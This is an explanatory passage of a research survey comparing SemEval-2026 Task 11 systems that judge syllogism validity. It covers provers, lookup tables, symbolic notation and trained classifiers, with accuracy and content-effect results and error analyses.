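The contest labels the argument "invalid", but Gemini answered "valid". There is a good case for that answer, because if there are any bikes, as Aristotle's logic assumes, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The argument fails only as a syllogism, because bikes appear in all three statements and the premises share no separate middle category. Kartáč and colleagues found the same pattern in an argument about birds, fish and animals. A lookup table has an advantage on such items because it contains the contest's definition of a valid syllogism.

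### Using a prover, always or only for ties

Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, to translate each statement into first-order logic, and Prover9, a theorem prover, to check whether the argument was valid. They also added formulas stating that the categories have members, to match Aristotle's logic. On the 191 test arguments, accuracy was 95.3% and the total content effect was 3.21.

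The prover greatly improved the small model's results. On 500 of the training arguments, Qwen3 alone was right 84.2% of the time, with a total content effect of 14.67. The full system was right 95.8% of the time, with a total content effect of 2.28. Notation also affected accuracy. The model wrote its formulas in LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting language common in training data, and a script converted them for the prover. When the model had to write in the prover's own notation, 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors and accuracy fell to 86.0%.

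The system still got 21 of the 500 training arguments wrong, but few of these errors were clearly its fault. According to Kartáč and colleagues, ten of the arguments had incorrect labels, nine depended on differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic, and two were badly translated. One mislabelled argument was that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so no birds are not flightless. This is valid, but the label was "invalid".

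They found no such labels in the test set, where four of ten errors were bad translations. In one, the model turned "not composed of computers" into a new category, "noncomputer", instead of negating "computer", so the prover treated the two as unrelated.

FregeLogic used its solver much less often, only for the 76 of 960 votes that split 3–2. The solver reversed 30 of these decisions, 19 correctly and 11 wrongly, for a net gain of eight right answers. All 11 wrong reversals rejected a valid argument. One was the penguin argument, whose original wording was that all penguins "belong to the class of birds". Akinfaderin and Diallo think that the translation model treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different categories, which broke the link to the conclusion.

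This also explains why the solver did so badly when it decided every case. A mistranslation usually makes a valid argument invalid, but it seldom makes an invalid one valid. The solver's 26-point "content effect" came from translation errors, not from beliefs.

### Symbols without a solver

QuaSAR leaves the verdict to the language model, so the most relevant entries are those in which a model judged partly or wholly symbolic arguments. Muhamad and colleagues compared four ways of writing the same English arguments:

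| Notation | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.1% | 10.63 |
| Predicates and their arguments | 77.5% | 8.17 |
| First-order logic | 96.9% | 3.19 |
| Standard sentences with letters | 99.0% | 2.13 |

The best version has the same form as the quasi-symbolic row in the first section's table. It beat first-order logic by only about four arguments. The paper doesn't state what gave the verdicts in this comparison, but only a language model could have judged the original wording. The result is encouraging for partial formalisation, but Gemini scored 98.4% on the original wording in the paper's main results, so changing the prompt or set-up may matter as much as changing the notation.

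The small Qwen3 model did worse with formulas than with English. When Kartáč and colleagues removed the prover and had the model judge its own formulas, accuracy fell from 84.2% on the original English to 79.2%, and the total content effect rose from 14.67 to 20.21. The formulas used words such as "electronicdevice" as names, so they did not hide the subject matter as letters would.

In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained Flan-T5-large, a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, on arguments in English, in formal notation or in both. ChatGPT wrote the initial translations. Training on English alone gave 93.2% accuracy and a total content effect of 9.57. Adding first-order logic lowered these to 90.6% and 8.55, which gave a slightly better ranking score (27.80 against 27.74) despite five more mistakes. A version trained only on first-order logic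 got 66.5% right but had a ranking score of 26.54, because its mistakes were spread fairly evenly.

These models had first been trained on FOLIO, the set of logic problems that Pan and colleagues used. In models without that training, adding formulas to the English slightly worsened accuracy and the content effect. The evidence here for mixing the two is therefore weak.

Two other teams put symbols into the training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real-world entities, and reached an accuracy of 96.3% with a total content effect of 2.15. They reported negative results for several methods, including structured chain-of-thought prompting. In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) combined symbolic abstractions with distillation (training a model on another model's solutions)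 and prompts refined by a language model. Their best model, Phi-4 14B, scored 31.16 on training arguments held out for testing. Since they used these methods together, the score doesn't show how much the symbols contributed.

### A perfect score without formalisation

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small language model, mDeBERTa, to label arguments directly, without translating them into logic. A program generated training examples from all 256 forms, using nouns from a dictionary database or meaningless symbols, and varied the wording. Combined with the contest's own data, this gave them 23,524 examples for subtask 1.

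The model got all 191 test arguments in subtask 1 right, even without the training methods designed to penalise content bias. Those methods seemed to matter in the multilingual subtask 3, where accuracy rose from 91.2% to 100% with a bias penalty and extra training examples from another dataset.

Shaikh and colleagues credit the meaningless symbols with helping the model separate logic from content. The evidence for this is thin, because on subtask 3 adding the symbols produced two more correct answers in one comparison and one fewer in another.

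The table below compares the systems on subtask 1. Some teams used test arguments and others used training arguments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Team | What becomes formal | What gives the verdict | Accuracy | Total content effect | Model alone: accuracy, effect | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The form of the argument | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | – | Test |
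| Muhamad and colleagues | All three statements, in standard sentences | Lookup table | 100% | 0 | 98.4%, 2.13 | Test |
| Kartáč and colleagues | All three statements, in first-order logic | Prover | 95.8% | 2.28 | 84.2%, 14.67 | Training |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | All three statements, used only for ties | Models' vote, then solver | 94.3% | 2.85 | 93.4%, 3.39 | Training |
| Abi Akl and colleagues | A formal copy beside the English | Trained model | 90.6% | 8.55 | 93.2%, 9.57 | Test |
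| Li and colleagues | Entities in the training data | Trained model | 96.3% | 2.15 | – | Test |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Nothing | Trained model | 100% | 0 | – | Test |

Full formalisation did very well when the translation was good and a table or solver gave the verdict. But it was not necessary for a perfect score, and it helped a 4-billion-parameter model far more than it helped Gemini, which had little room to improve.

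### Extra premises and other languages

The harder subtasks depend more on finding the right statements and translating them correctly. In one item with irrelevant premises, the conclusion is that circles are not triangles. A system needs the premises that no circles are three-sided figures and that all triangles are three-sided figures. It should ignore the others, such as one about isosceles triangles.

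Kartáč and colleagues also used the prover to choose the relevant premises. If an argument was valid, their system removed one premise at a time and marked it as relevant if the conclusion no longer followed. On their validation data for subtask 2, this gave an F1 score of 87.8%, compared with 72.7% when a language model chose the premises from the formulas. The advantage again depended on the model. Gemini alone scored 98.9% on choosing premises, compared with 95.4% for Muhamad and colleagues' parser, although it was less accurate about validity.

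An argument can lose its logical form in translation, before any program processes it. One English argument was that not every dog is a poodle and every dog is a canine, so some canines are not poodles. The French version used *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", so the second premise stated that every dog is a dog. This left only two categories, and Muhamad and colleagues' parser rejected a valid argument. Their system got 100% of subtask 3 right when Gemini first put the logical structure into English, and 96.9% without that step.

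No system scored 100 on subtask 4, which combined both difficulties. The winner judged validity perfectly but had an F1 score of 94.4% for choosing premises. The runner-up's accuracy was 90.1%. Shaikh and colleagues, who had perfect scores on the other three subtasks, came sixth with 89.1%.

### Beyond 256 forms

The contest suits full formalisation unusually well. Each argument in subtask 1 has three short statements, and its validity depends only on which of 256 forms it takes. A program can store the correct verdict for every form, or generate thousands of training examples of each. It can safely discard the subject matter, which the contest makes irrelevant by design.

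Most questions aren't like this. In the clinical trial question about vitamin D, replacing the medical terms with letters would remove the link that decides the answer. Even in the contest, wording such as "belong to the class of" made a translation fail, and longer texts have many more places where translation can fail.

The contest also scored only verdicts and choices of premises, not explanations, so its results are evidence about accuracy and one kind of robustness but not about faithfulness. In the lookup systems, the verdict follows from the written form, as it does in a solver pipeline, but Shaikh and colleagues' model matched those systems' perfect score on subtask 1 by producing a label with no reasoning.
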